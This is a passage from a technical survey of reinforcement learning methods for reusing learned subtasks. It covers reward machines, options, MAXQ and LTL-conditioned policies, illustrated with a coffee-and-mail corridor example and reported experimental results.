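The setting made reuse easier in several ways. The agent received the formula for each task and error-free labels for the events. Later tasks shared most of their events with earlier ones, and the researchers chose the order of the tasks. In OfficeWorld, phase 2 needed only one new subtask, reaching the office. The worlds were small grids with a table entry for every cell, so moving the coffee machine would make the stored values for "coffee" wrong. A learning rate of 1 also lets the agent discard bad starting values quickly, because it replaces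 an estimate completely at the first visit. That works when actions have no random effects, but otherwise the estimates would keep jumping.

The memory can also become large. A task to collect n items in any order has 2ⁿ − 1 unfinished states, one for each set of items still missing. Two items give 3 states and ten items give 1,023. QRM updates all of them after every step.

The experiments therefore show only that, when a person supplies the formulas and events and the map stays the same, an agent can reuse solved steps in tasks with new connectives, new orders and longer chains. Later research has mostly tried to remove the need for hand-written formulas and perfect labels.

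### Learning the machine from experience

An agent without a formula can try to infer the machine from the rewards it receives. It starts with a simple guess and learns a policy for it. When an episode contradicts the guess, for example with an unexpected reward, the agent stores the episode as a counterexample and searches for a machine that fits all the stored episodes.

Krug and Neider (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, use this procedure without a labelling function. They argue that such a function must be general enough to cover many tasks, yet specific enough for each one. In the corridor, someone who never defined a "printer" event could not write a printer task. Krug and Neider let the machine's transitions test the raw state instead. A transition might apply when the agent's position is at least 8 and less than 9, and the agent infers such limits from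 its counterexamples. The agent starts with a one-state machine and adds states only when no smaller machine fits. In their tests, the method matched existing reward-machine methods, which receive labels, and beat ordinary reinforcement learning.

Their method is also called LSRM, but each time it finds a new machine, it creates new Q-tables and starts learning again. The method of Zheng and colleagues only adds states, so it never has to discard a table.

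Noise in the rewards is another problem for learned machines. If the price of gold varies from one sale to the next, there may be no ordinary machine that fits the data, or the learned one may grow very large because it encodes every variation as part of the task. Corazza and colleagues let transitions give random rewards and show that a learned machine leads to the same best policy as long as its average reward at each step is right. The agent must know a limit on how far the noise can spread.

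An agent can also infer a task from an expert's behaviour. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (2025) does this without seeing the rewards or the machine's states, but needs the labels to be given. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026), by the same team of Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, infers the labels too. It uses the fact that an expert who acts differently in the same cell after two different histories must be in two different machine states. In the corridor, an expert fetching coffee and mail steps right from cell 3 at first but left after visiting cell 5, so the visit to cell 5 must have changed the machine's state. A logic solver then searches for all combinations of machine and labels that fit every such pair of histories.

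Shehab and colleagues tested this on 4-by-4 grids. For a robot that patrolled four rooms in order, nine steps of history were enough to recover the machine and the grouping of cells into rooms. This used more than 414 million pairs of histories, or 24.8 gigabytes. A version that chose informative pairs used about 292,000 pairs and 0.15 gigabytes, and halved the running time to about an hour. It reached the correct set of solutions in 96.6% of trials. The method assumes a small, discrete world and exact knowledge of the expert's action probabilities.

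The solutions are correct only up to renaming, so the coffee machine might be event 2 in one solution and event 3 in another. This does not matter for a single task, but to reuse a solved step, an agent has to know that the two events are the same. It could compare the cells where they occur, but only if the map has not changed.

### Machines that refer to kinds of objects

A reward machine that names each object separately grows quickly when a task involves many similar objects. *FORM* (Ardon, Parac and colleagues, 2025) labels transitions with first-order logic, which can express "all yellow checkpoints" or "any blue checkpoint". The task "visit all yellow checkpoints, then the goal" then needs only one state for the checkpoints, however many there are. The agent learns these machines from its own episodes and trains a separate policy for each machine state.

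In the hardest of the three tasks used to test FORM, the agent had to visit any blue checkpoint, all the yellow ones, one particular checkpoint and finally the goal. FORM learned the correct reward machine. An earlier method that names each object needed a machine with two more states and twice as many transitions, and ran out of time.

Ardon and colleagues also tested transfer by moving an agent that had learned to visit two yellow checkpoints to grids with four and six. The agent kept the machine and left its policy for reaching the goal unchanged, but continued training its policy for visiting the checkpoints. It learned much faster than an agent that started from scratch.

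Because the formula stayed the same when the number of subgoals changed, first-order logic turns some longer chains into new instances of the same task. The agent still needs memory, however. The checkpoint policy receives one extra input per checkpoint, which records whether the agent has visited it. With six checkpoints, the policy has to learn to handle 64 possible combinations of these inputs. A change from "all yellow" to "any yellow", or a new order, would still require a different machine.

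### When event detectors make mistakes

A robot's sensors sometimes report an event that did not happen or miss one that did. Even accurate sensors can mislead when events are rare. Parac and colleagues give the example of a coffee sensor in OfficeWorld that is right 99% of the time. Only two of the 108 cells contain coffee, so when the sensor reports coffee, the probability that the agent is in one of those cells is only 65%. A standard learner that treats every label as correct will build these errors into its machine.

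Prob-IRM samples several possible versions of each episode from the event probabilities and gives more weight to versions that occur often. It then looks for a simple machine that explains most of the weighted examples, so it can ignore some of them as noise. The tests used sensors whose readings were right 100%, 90% and 80% of the time, with the noise limited to the first event each task needs, or to both items in the coffee-and-mail task.

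Prob-IRM did about as well as an agent with a correct hand-written reward machine on two tasks, "coffee then office" and collecting coffee and mail before going to the office. This held at all three noise levels, though Prob-IRM took longer because it had to learn the reward machine first. On the task of visiting A, B, C and D in order, it succeeded at the 100% and 90% noise settings, but its average fell at the 80% setting, mainly because of one difficult run. An earlier method that assumes perfect labels did well only without noise. An agent with a recurrent neural network, which has to learn its own memory, never solved these tasks reliably.

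Longer chains remain a problem. With 80% accuracy, performance was high for up to three locations, began to fall at four, and dropped sharply at five. The agent needs some episodes without errors to learn the right machine, and these become rarer as the chain grows. Even for the readings at the goals alone, the chance that all are correct is about 51% with three goals and 33% with five. Finding the machine also takes up more of the running time. It took less than 1% in the two coffee tasks, but 27% on average with four locations at 80% accuracy, and up to 75% in the worst case.

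Two other limitations affect reuse. If an agent stays in one cell, Prob-IRM treats each reading as new evidence. In the coffee example, its belief that it has the coffee rises from 65% to 96% after two more identical readings, although it has learned nothing new. The learned machine can also leave out a necessary step. Suppose the only way to the office leads past the coffee machine. Every successful episode then includes both, and the simplest learned machine that fits these episodes rewards just "office". This works on the original map, but if someone opens a second door to the office, the agent will walk in without coffee.

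*RM-VLM* derives reward machines from task descriptions in ordinary language and connects their events to what the agent sees. A person does not have to write the formula, but an error in either step would give the agent the wrong task.

### One skill for each event

Unlike LSRM, which trains on every new task, *Skill Machines* (2022) combines reward machines with the Boolean algebra so that an agent can attempt a new task immediately. The agent first learns a basic skill for each event, using values that cover every goal, good or bad. Given the reward machine for a new task, it assigns each machine state a Boolean expression over the events. The algebra turns each expression into a combined skill, which the agent follows until the machine changes state.

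For "coffee and mail", the first state gets the expression "coffee or mail", and the state after the coffee pickup gets "mail". The agent takes the shortest route, from cell 3 to the coffee and then to the mail. Switching from "and" to "or", reversing the order or adding a step changes only the machine and its expressions. The agent doesn't have to learn new movements if it already has skills for the events in the new task. It would first have to learn a skill for the printer.

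*Skill Machines* proves that for every reward machine some assignment of skills gives the best policy. Finding that assignment is a separate problem, and the obvious choice can be poor because the best skill for one stage can depend on later stages. If the task is to deliver both items to the office, "coffee or mail" again sends the agent from cell 3 to the coffee, and the route takes 17 steps. Assigning "mail" to the first state gives the best route of 13 steps, because the agent then collects the coffee on its way to the office.

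## Chaining learned skills in a new order

An agent with one skill per event can attempt a new formula by running its skills one after another. The route may be longer than necessary, and a skill may fail when it starts from an unfamiliar place. Both problems depend on where each skill starts and stops.

### Skills as long actions

In *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) define a skill, or *option*, by three parts: the states where it can start, a policy that picks actions while it runs, and a stopping rule that gives the probability of ending in each state. For example, a skill for opening doors can start only where there is a door. Its policy is to reach for the knob and turn it, and the skill stops once the door is open. A single action is a skill that always lasts one step, so an agent can choose among skills just as it chooses among actions.

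Q-learning needs only a small change:

Q(s, o) ← (1 − α) × Q(s, o) + α × [R + 0.9^k × max Q(s′, o′)].

Here o is the skill, k is the number of steps it took, R is the discounted reward it collected, and s′ is the state where it stopped. Suppose the task in the corridor is "coffee, then office", the learning rate is 1, and the agent has a skill for each event. After the agent's first success, the "office" skill has a value of 0.9⁴, or 0.656, in cell 5 when the agent has coffee. After the second success, the "coffee" skill has a value of 0.9² × 0.656 = 0.531 in cell 3. An agent learning from single steps would need seven successes to carry the reward back to cell 3.

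Sutton and colleagues allow one skill to follow another only if the first stops in a state where the second can start. If "mail" stops in cell 0 and the agent has never practised "coffee" from there, the chain "mail, then coffee" fails.

### The value of a subtask and the value of finishing

Dietterich (2008), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, a paper first published in 2000, splits the value of choosing a subtask into two parts:

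Q(i, s, a) = V(a, s) + C(i, s, a).

V(a, s) is the reward the agent collects while it carries out subtask a from state s. C(i, s, a) is the discounted reward it collects afterwards, while it finishes the parent task i.

Dietterich's example is a taxi on a 5-by-5 grid that fetches a passenger and drives them to a destination. Each action has a reward of −1, and the delivery adds 20. When the taxi is one step from the passenger and the whole job takes ten actions, the job's value is 20 − 10 = 10. This is the sum of −2 for getting the passenger, which takes two actions, and 20 − 8 = 12 for finishing the job, which takes eight more. The −2 is itself the sum of −1 for the drive and −1 for the pickup.

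The value of a subtask, V, does not depend on the parent task, so the agent can use the same values for driving to a place whether it is fetching the passenger or delivering them. The completion values, C, are specific to each parent task, so when the order of the subtasks changes, the agent can keep what it knows about each subtask but has to learn the completion values again.

### Good skills in a poor chain

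Suppose someone puts a second coffee machine in cell 2, and the "office" skill can start only when the agent holds coffee. The "coffee" skill takes the agent to the nearest machine, which is the best way to get coffee. From cell 3, the agent takes one step left to the machine and then eight steps to the office, for a total of nine. Fetching the coffee from cell 5 instead takes seven.

| Task | Coffee from cell 2 | Coffee from cell 5 |
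|---|---|---|
| Coffee, then office | 9 steps, value 0.430 | 7 steps, value 0.531 |
| Coffee, then mail | 3 steps, value 0.810 | 7 steps, value 0.531 |

The chain is suboptimal even though each skill is optimal on its own. Dietterich calls a solution *hierarchically optimal* if it is the best one the given subtasks allow, and *recursively optimal* if each subtask is solved as well as possible without regard to what follows. The seven-step route for "coffee, then office" is hierarchically optimal, and the nine-step route is recursively optimal. The MAXQ learning algorithm is designed for recursive optimality because a subtask's solution is easier to reuse if it does not depend on the parent task.

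One remedy is to reward the agent during practice based on where a skill ends. The office is worth 0.478 from cell 2 and 0.656 from cell 5. If the "coffee" skill earns these amounts on arrival, going left from cell 3 is worth 0.478 and going right is worth 0.9 × 0.656 = 0.590, so the skill now goes right. But the same change makes "coffee, then mail" take seven steps instead of three. Dietterich suggests defining a few versions of a subtask with different end rewards, such as "coffee from cell 2" and "coffee from cell 5" here, and letting the parent task choose among them. An agent can also avoid the problem by learning a single policy that takes later subgoals into account.

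An agent that runs each skill to its end can also lose performance when chance throws it off course partway through, because a different skill may then be better. *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Jing, 2026) compares such agents with agents that choose again at every step. In a small grid, an agent that learned to choose skills on the assumption that each would run to its end took 12 steps on average. Choosing again at every step reduced the average to 11. When the agent also learned on the assumption that it would choose again at every step, the average fell to 8.

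The same two changes cut the route of an agent with eight skills from 28.9 steps to 23.4, and then to 16.8, in a four-room grid where a third of moves went to a random neighbouring cell. But agents that chose a skill again at every step from the start of training learned less well, because running a skill to its end helps an agent explore.

### LTL-Transfer

A formula in linear temporal logic for "mail, then coffee" might allow or forbid the agent to pass the coffee machine on its way to the mail. In *LTL-Transfer* (Liu, Shah and colleagues, 2022), the agent checks such conditions before it reuses a skill.

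The agent first learns a set of training formulas, with a separate policy for each state of the reward machine. One policy can lead to different events from different cells. In the original corridor, for example, the best policy for "coffee and mail" goes to the coffee first from cell 3 and to the mail first from cell 2. LTL-Transfer runs each policy many times from every cell, counts how often each event ends the stage, and splits the policy into one skill per outcome. Each skill's label gives the condition that holds while the skill runs, such as "no coffee and no mail yet", and the condition that completes it, such as "mail". The agent also stores the probability of that outcome from each cell. For "mail", the probability is 1 from cell 2 and 0 from cell 3.

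Given a new formula, the agent builds a reward machine for it and deletes every transition that no skill matches. If no path to success remains, the agent declines the task. Otherwise it runs the matching skill most likely to succeed from its current cell. If the machine does not change state, the agent discards that skill and tries the next, and gives up when none is left.

Liu and colleagues compare two matching rules. The *Constrained* rule requires everything the skill's label allows to fit the planned transition. The *Relaxed* rule requires only that the label and the transition overlap and that nothing the label allows could make the task fail permanently. The table applies both rules to a skill learned on "eventually mail", as a candidate for the first step of three new tasks. The skill's label is "no mail yet" and then "mail".

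| New task | Constrained | Relaxed |
|---|---|---|
| Mail, then office | Match | Match |
| Coffee and mail, in any order | No match | Match |
| Mail, then coffee, with no coffee before the mail | No match | No match |

The mail skill's label allows the agent to pick up coffee on the way to the mail. Doing so would only change which stage comes next in the second task, but it would break the rule in the third. From cell 3, the skill would in fact be safe, since the mail policy goes straight left and never reaches the coffee machine. The agent still does not use it, because it checks only the label and not the route the policy would take.

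Liu and colleagues tested the method on Minecraft-like 19-by-19 grids. After training on 50 formulas, the agent completed over 90% of 500 unseen ones without further learning, and it never broke an ordering rule. A neural network policy that takes formulas as input and was trained on the same 50 broke such rules about as often as random actions did. Both methods were nearly perfect on formulas that forbade nothing. The agent completed more formulas under the Relaxed rule than under the Constrained rule. Under the Constrained rule, it failed mostly because it found no path at the start, and under the Relaxed rule, mostly because it ran out of skills partway.

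They also tested the method on Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm, in a mock household of 25 grid cells. The robot learned two tasks in simulation: taking a book to desk A, and taking juice to desk B. It then completed eight new tasks, which covered delivering both items in either order and to every combination of desks. As expected, it did not attempt two other tasks that forbade touching certain objects too early. For instance, the label on its skill for fetching the book did not rule out touching the juice.

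The method needs a fixed map because the success probabilities are specific to particular cells. On the large grids, Liu and colleagues computed these probabilities on a cluster. The method also picks skills by their chance of success rather than route length, so it can produce chains like the nine-step one.

### When extra skills slow learning

An agent with useful skills may still need to learn part of a new task, and the skills can slow that learning. In *The Utility of Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, Jong, Hester and Stone (2008) gave an agent four perfect skills, one for reaching each doorway in a four-room grid. The only reward was at a goal inside one of the rooms. With these skills available everywhere from the start, the agent learned more slowly than one using plain Q-learning.

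Until it first finds the goal, an agent that has skills from the first episode moves at random, and every skill it picks takes it to a doorway at least five steps from the goal. With four single steps and four skills to pick from, the chance of picking five single steps in a row is about 3%, and those steps must also go the right way. Agents that received the skills after 20 episodes, or that could not use them in the goal's room, learned faster than plain Q-learning. An agent that brings a library of skills from earlier tasks has them from the first episode, which was the worst case here.

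Optimistic starting values removed both the harm and the benefit of skills. Even an agent with a skill that led straight to the goal learned no faster, because it still had to try every worse action often enough to rule it out. Skills helped much more when they replaced single steps outside the goal's room, because the agent then had fewer choices to explore.

In *When Do Skills Help Reinforcement Learning?*, Li, Poesia and Solar-Lezama (2024) measure this trade-off in tasks without chance events by multiplying the number of available actions by the average length of the shortest solution. In the corridor, "coffee, then office" takes seven steps with two actions, which gives 14. With three added skills, the task takes two choices among five actions, which gives 10. With six skills the result is 16, so the agent would be worse off than with none.

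Li and colleagues prove that skills help less when solutions share few repeated parts, and tests in four environments, including a small Rubik's cube, supported this result. Skills therefore suit a family of errands that keeps returning to the same few places. The paper also proves that skills help exploration more than they help learning from existing data. In some environments, adding fixed sequences of actions always makes learning harder.

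Faster learning with more skills doesn't prove that the skills themselves are useful. Liu and Jing (2026), in *When Do Options Help?*, studied option-critic, an algorithm that learns skills and how to choose among them from the same reward. It reached the goal in 963 steps with one skill and 117 with eight. When they forced every skill to stop after one step, they saw nearly the same gain, from 963 steps to 122.

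Extra skills helped because each skill's policy had settled on a bad action in about 60% of cells, and all eight skills were rarely wrong in the same cell. In a version with a different reward, adding random actions inside the skills shortened the single-skill route from 307 steps to 55, and extra skills then no longer helped. The skills in these experiments were learned within one task, so the results don't count against reusing solved subtasks, but they show the need for a comparison with a single well-trained policy.

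### Will a skill survive a change of order?

Robot skills can fail much more often when chained than when run separately. Wagh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Recovering from Observation-Space Shift at Long-Horizon Skill Seams*, combined 13 simulated kitchen skills, learned by imitation, into ten different three-step chains. The skills succeeded 79% of the time on average when each began from its usual starting scene. If failures were independent, the chains would succeed about half the time. They succeeded only 7.6% of the time, though Wagh and colleagues had picked the chains that failed most.

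Resetting the robot's arm between skills barely helped. In a separate run, also restoring drawers and other objects that earlier skills had moved raised the success rate from 9.8% to 51.8%. Restoring an object makes sense only when its change is a side effect that confuses the next skill, because the next skill may need the change, as when the robot must put a bowl in a drawer that an earlier skill opened.

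*Diagnosing Semantic Handoff Failures in Agent-Orchestrated Vision-Language-Action Skill Composition* (2026) reports similar failures and argues that robots probably need training data from scenes that earlier skills leave behind. *Demonstration-Free Skill Composition for Navigation and Manipulation* (2026) describes one way to do this by running each trained skill, storing the states where it succeeds, and starting the next skill's training from those states. This prepares a skill to follow one particular skill, but a new order may put a different one before it.

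Five questions follow for anyone who wants to reuse a skill in a new order:

1. Can it start wherever the new predecessor stops? If the agent has practised "office" only from cell 5 onwards, the skill may be useless in cell 0, where "mail, then office" needs it.
2. Can it stop in more than one place? If not, solving it in isolation costs the chain nothing, as Dietterich points out. If so, compare the cost of the next step from each stopping place.
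3. Did the agent learn it with a particular next step in mind? A "coffee" skill tuned for the office adds four steps when the mail comes next.
4. What might it touch on the way? Walking from the mail to the office takes the agent past the coffee machine, which matters if the new task forbids coffee.
5. What does it leave changed? If the next skill has never started from such a scene, it needs practice there, or something has to undo the change first.

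## Training one policy to follow task formulas it has not seen

A skill often fails when skills run in a new order because it has only started from the states left by the skill that used to come before it. One way to avoid this is to train a single neural network on a very large number of formulas, so that it practices each subgoal after many different ones. The network takes the formula as input along with the agent's observations, so the agent can attempt a new formula without further training.

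The formula changes between training and test, but the events, the sensors, the actions and their effects stay the same. The agent also gets the correct event labels at every step. The map can also vary, and in most of the experiments below the objects appear in new random places in each episode. The network therefore has to learn to find the coffee machine wherever it is, whereas the skills in LTL-Transfer work only on the map where the agent learned them.

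A generator produces the training formulas, so the agent again learns from a fixed pool of tasks. The generator can make so many formulas that those used for testing are nearly always new to the agent, but their shapes are familiar. Success on formulas that are longer or more complicated than the generator can make is better evidence of structural transfer.

### Reading the whole formula

In *LTL2Action*, Vaezipoor, Li and colleagues (2021) gave the network the formula itself. After every step the agent progresses the formula with the current event label, as described earlier, and passes what remains to the network. It receives a reward of 1 when the formula becomes "true" and −1 when it becomes "false", for example when the agent touches something it must avoid. They proved that a policy that sees only the current state and the remaining formula can do as well as one that remembers the whole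 episode.

To turn a formula into numbers, they write it as a tree, with operators such as "and" and "eventually" at the branching points and events at the ends. A graph neural network gives each point in the tree a list of numbers and repeatedly updates that list using the points below. After a fixed number of rounds, the numbers at the top describe the whole formula. The same update rules apply wherever an operator occurs, so the network can process trees of unfamiliar shapes.

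The agent can learn some of this logic before it learns to move. Vaezipoor and colleagues first trained the formula reader in a world with a single state, where each action makes one event true and the agent has to complete formulas in as few actions as possible. This pretraining sped up learning in the full environment.

Conditioning the policy on the whole formula matters when an early choice rules out a later one. Suppose there are two rooms whose doors lock behind the agent. One contains a blue and a red square, the other a blue and a green one. The task is either "blue, then red" or "blue, then green", with equal probability. An agent given only its next subgoal, "blue", picks the wrong room half the time, while an agent given the whole formula can always succeed.

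The main tests used a 7-by-7 grid with twelve letters, each in two random cells. In one set of tasks the agent had to complete several chains of letters in parallel, and in another it also had to avoid certain letters. The table gives the average reward, where 1 means the agent always succeeded. The "next events" agent was told only which events would advance or break the formula.

| Test | Whole formula | Next events |
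|---|---|---|
| Parallel chains, as in training | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15 letters per chain (training: up to 5) | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| 12 chains (training: up to 4) | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Avoidance, as in training | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| 6 letters per chain (training: up to 3) | 0.99 | 0.71 |
| 3 chains (training: up to 2) | 0.64 | 0.58 |

Both agents coped with longer chains when there was nothing to avoid, but the whole-formula agent was faster, and its discounted return on chains of 15 was about twice as high. When there were letters to avoid, reading the whole formula helped a lot on longer chains. Both agents struggled with a third parallel chain, probably because they had trained with at most two.

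### An automaton for tasks that never end

Progression gives no reward for a task such as "go to the office and stay there", because no finite number of steps makes the formula true. Later methods therefore translate the formula into a *limit-deterministic Büchi automaton*. It works like a reward machine but has accepting states instead of final ones, and a run satisfies the formula if it visits accepting states infinitely often. In some automaton states, the agent can take an extra action, a *jump*, which changes the automaton state without moving the agent in the environment. A run contains at most one jump, and all other transitions are deterministic.

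This example adapts one from *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions* (Abate, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2026) to the corridor. "Always φ" means that φ is true at every step from now on. The formula is "eventually coffee, and eventually always office", so the agent must fetch coffee at some point and eventually stay in the office permanently. Suppose the agent can also stand still.

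| State | What remains | How the state changes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (start) | Coffee, and settling in the office | The coffee event leads to state 1 |
| 1 | Settling in the office | The agent may jump to state 2 |
| 2 (accepting) | Being in the office at every step | Any label without "office" leads to state 3 |
| 3 | The task has failed | It never changes |

From cell 3, the agent reaches the coffee in two steps and the automaton moves to state 1. If the agent jumps immediately, it fails, because its next step takes it to cell 6, which is not the office. If it walks to the office before jumping and then stands still, the automaton stays in state 2 forever. Each visit to an accepting state gives a reward of 1.

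### Reading a sequence of subgoals

An automaton for a new formula has states that did not occur in training, so the agent needs a common way to describe all states. DeepLTL, which Jackermeier and Abate published in 2025, describes a state by the paths that lead from it to an accepting state and then keep returning to one. Each step on a path becomes a subgoal that specifies which labels the agent has to reach and which it has to avoid meanwhile. The network trains on random sequences of these subgoals, starting with easy ones. It doesn't have to learn what "until" or "eventually" means, because the automaton handles these operators.

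In the corridor, "coffee and mail" has two sequences: coffee then mail, and mail then coffee. The agent estimates the value of both with its learned value function and follows the better one, which from cell 3 is coffee then mail. "Coffee or mail" also has two sequences, each one step long. Changing the connective therefore changes only the list of sequences, and the same network carries them out.

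The list can become very long, since eight items in any order give 40,320 sequences. Abate and colleagues found that DeepLTL could not produce an action within ten minutes on several families of formulas, including one whose automata had 233 states on average. Their method, SemLTL, builds an automaton state only when the agent reaches it. It succeeded 99% of the time on that family and built about five states per episode.

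SemLTL describes a state by the part of the formula still to be satisfied. One of its measures, *trueness*, treats each "eventually" part as an independent yes-or-no variable and gives the share of combinations that make the formula true. For "coffee and mail" that is 0.25. After the coffee, only "mail" remains, with a trueness of 0.5, so the coffee event raises trueness by 0.25. For "coffee or mail", the coffee event raises trueness from 0.75 to 1, which is also an increase of 0.25, so the change in trueness alone cannot distinguish "and" from "or". Another measure records which events still matter after each event. After the coffee, the mail still matters for "and" but not for "or".

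On the largest automata, with more than 1,000 states, SemLTL succeeded 91% of the time in the letter grid and 79% in a world of coloured zones, compared with 12% and 39% for LTL2Action. On small automata, DeepLTL did as well as SemLTL.

### One subgoal at a time

In *One Subgoal at a Time*, Guo, Işık and colleagues (2025) argue that an agent generalises better if it never receives the sequence of subgoals. Their method, GenZ-LTL, also takes its subgoals from an automaton, but gives the network only the current one, such as "reach blue, avoid green and yellow". Because the network trained only on single subgoals, a chain of twelve is no harder for it to interpret than one.

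GenZ-LTL also treats avoidance as a hard constraint. The usual reward of 1 for success and −1 for a violation lets an agent trade safety for speed. Suppose a two-step route has a 20% risk of ending in a forbidden zone, and a safe detour takes eight steps. With a discount of 0.9, the risky route is worth 0.9 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.54 and the detour only 0.478, so the agent takes the risk. GenZ-LTL instead learns two value functions. V_r estimates the reward for reaching the subgoal, and V_h estimates the worst violation along the way. Where a safe route exists, training maximises V_r on the condition that V_h shows no violation. Where none exists, it makes the worst violation as small as possible. If the automaton offers several subgoals, the agent picks the one with the highest

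V_r − λ × V_h,

where λ is a weight that the method learns for each situation.

If a subgoal takes much longer than any did in training, the agent gives up on it and tries another. For example, in the formula "(blue and green) or magenta", the subgoal "blue and green" is impossible if the two zones do not overlap. Other methods got stuck on it, while GenZ-LTL moved on to magenta.

GenZ-LTL also simplifies the network's input, a technique called *observation reduction*. In the world of coloured zones, the agent has one distance sensor per colour. GenZ-LTL gives the network only the distances to the colour the agent must reach and the distances to the nearest zone of any colour it must avoid. "Reach blue, avoid green" and "reach yellow, avoid magenta" then give the network the same kind of input, so practice on one helps with the other. The technique requires an observation that splits into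 a separate part for each event, parts that all work in the same way, and a known rule for merging several "avoid" readings into one. For distance sensors, the rule is to take the minimum.

In the GenZ-LTL paper's own tests, with 5 training runs and 100 episodes per run, GenZ-LTL succeeded on 93% to 100% of attempts at each of 16 complex formulas and broke a rule in at most 2% of attempts. DeepLTL's success rates ranged from 71% to 97%, but it needed fewer steps on the four easier formulas in the zone world. On tasks that never end, GenZ-LTL broke a rule in at most 7% of runs, while DeepLTL did so in 4% to 39%.

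Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the method is greedy. It can fail on a solvable task because completing one subgoal may make a later one impossible.

### A Boolean formula for each step

*Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues, 2026) returns to sequences but describes each step more compactly. DeepLTL lists every label that completes a step. With events a, b, c and d, that list might be {a}, {a, b}, {a, d} and {a, b, d}. The paper's method, StructLTL, uses a standard algorithm from circuit design to find the shortest equivalent formula, "a and not c". The network learns a vector for each event and fixed ways to combine vectors for "not", "and" and "or", so it can represent combinations of familiar events that it has not seen in training.

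An attention mechanism then adjusts the network's representation of the current step based on later steps, giving less weight to those further ahead. The policy trains on random sequences of one or two steps, plus tasks that require it to keep a condition true for a while. As in DeepLTL, the value function chooses among the sequences for a new formula.

To test foresight, Jackermeier and colleagues trained agents in a changed zone world, where all green zones disappear once the agent enters a purple one. An agent that needs both colours must therefore visit green first. The second environment is a warehouse with crates, vases, two regions and a door, where several events can be true at once. GenZ-LTL's observation reduction does not work in the warehouse, so the method ran without it there. The comparison used 10 training runs and 512 episodes per run. The table shows success rates for five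 of the 18 tasks that have an end.

| Task | LTL2Action | DeepLTL | GenZ-LTL | StructLTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zones: green, then yellow without touching red, and purple at some point | 28% | 88% | 49% | 94% |
| Zones: green before any yellow, and one of yellow, purple or red | 35% | 89% | 65% | 94% |
| Zones: all four colours in any order | 35% | 78% | 51% | 92% |
| Warehouse: carry a crate to region B without putting it down on the way | 41% | 67% | 6% | 95% |
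| Warehouse: reach region A with nothing in hand, then the door, then region B | 36% | 88% | 93% | 80% |

The three zone tasks require foresight, and GenZ-LTL succeeds on only about half to two thirds of attempts. Its network has no information that green comes later, so the agent often enters purple too soon. The problem is worse for larger formulas. In another test, the agent had to visit purple at some point and also go to red, yellow and green in that order, without returning to red after yellow. GenZ-LTL succeeded 13% of the time, DeepLTL 47% and StructLTL 81%.

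GenZ-LTL has advantages on tasks where it is enough to consider only the next subgoal. On the five other zone tasks, it succeeded 92% to 100% of the time, about the same as StructLTL. In successful episodes, it took fewer steps than StructLTL on all eight zone tasks, for example 179 instead of 222 on one of them. StructLTL clearly lost on only one warehouse task with an end, shown in the last row of the table, where both DeepLTL and GenZ-LTL did better.

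StructLTL must still build the automaton and search its paths, so it shares DeepLTL's difficulty with formulas whose steps can be done in very many orders. For chains of 12 steps, this preparation took less than half a second and was needed only once per formula. *SpecMAGIC* (2026) takes a similar approach for teams of agents. A central planner chooses reach-and-avoid subtasks, and each agent carries them out with its own policy. The method still worked well as teams grew, but the central planner may limit team size.

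### Longer chains and larger combinations

Jackermeier and colleagues also tested StructLTL on chains of up to 12 subgoals, after training it on sequences of at most two. Its success rate fell somewhat as the chains grew but remained high, and it did better than the other methods. In a similar test by Guo and colleagues, also with chains of up to 12, GenZ-LTL kept a high success rate while DeepLTL's fell quickly. Such chains favour transfer because in most of them the agent can complete each subgoal without planning for later ones.

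Another experiment used short chains with more complex individual steps. The agents trained in the warehouse on conditions that joined at most two events, such as "holding a crate and in region A". They then had to satisfy three at once, such as "holding a crate and a vase in region A". In three of the six tasks, they also had to put both objects down in that region without leaving it.

| Task | DeepLTL | GenZ-LTL | StructLTL |
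|---|---|---|---|
| Hold both objects in region A | 78% | 77% | 97% |
| Hold both objects in region B | 70% | 75% | 96% |
| Hold both objects at the door | 70% | 57% | 95% |
| Also put them down in region A | 4% | 59% | 96% |
| Also put them down in region B | 11% | 65% | 89% |
| Also put them down at the door | 12% | 45% | 77% |

StructLTL did best on every task, although its results on the last one varied a lot between training runs. Here "and" means that all the conditions hold at the same moment, as in the Boolean task algebra. The experiment shows that a network can learn to combine conditions this way without a separate value function for every goal.

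### Learning to recognise the events

LTL2Action, DeepLTL, SemLTL, GenZ-LTL and StructLTL need a function that reports which events are true. A robot with only a camera would have to learn to recognise the coffee machine, possibly without labelled images. *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization* (Pannacci, Fanti and colleagues, 2026) trains an image classifier for events together with an LTL2Action policy. Training uses the formula, the images the agent saw and the reward it received, but never the true event labels.

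The classifier gives a probability for each event in each image. The method uses these probabilities to compute how likely each state of the formula's automaton is at each step. From that, it predicts the reward. If the prediction differs from the actual reward, the method adjusts the classifier. For example, if the automaton predicts success at a step that gave no reward, the classifier has probably misclassified an image.

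Rewards from a single task may not be enough to teach the agent to recognise events. If the only task were "coffee and mail", a classifier that swapped the two labels would predict every reward correctly. Adding the task "coffee, then mail" would reveal the mistake, because success would sometimes come at a different step than predicted. Training on many formulas therefore helps the agent to recognise events as well as to follow formulas.

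The tests used images of a 7-by-7 grid with five kinds of objects, and the agent trained on 10,000 formulas. On tasks with parallel chains, it trained on chains of up to 5 objects and scored 0.999 on chains of 15, the same as an agent given true labels. An earlier method that also learns without labels scored 0.43. On tasks with an object to avoid, the agent scored 0.77 on chains longer than those in training, and the agent given true labels scored 0.75.

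In a continuous world with coloured zones, the classifier was right more than 95% of the time, and the agent did almost as well as with true labels on tasks without avoidance. Every method failed on avoidance tasks, including the one with true labels, so the failure came from the policy rather than the classifier. The method assumes that exactly one event is true at a time. The tests covered only events that depend on the agent's location, so an event such as holding an object would be harder.

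### New events and changed rules

These experiments are good evidence that a trained policy can handle new orderings, new connectives, longer chains and larger combinations of conditions, but in all of them the agent had practised every event during training. Vaezipoor and colleagues describe their results with new events as preliminary. A network that learns a separate list of numbers for each event has none for an event added after training, such as one involving a newly installed printer.

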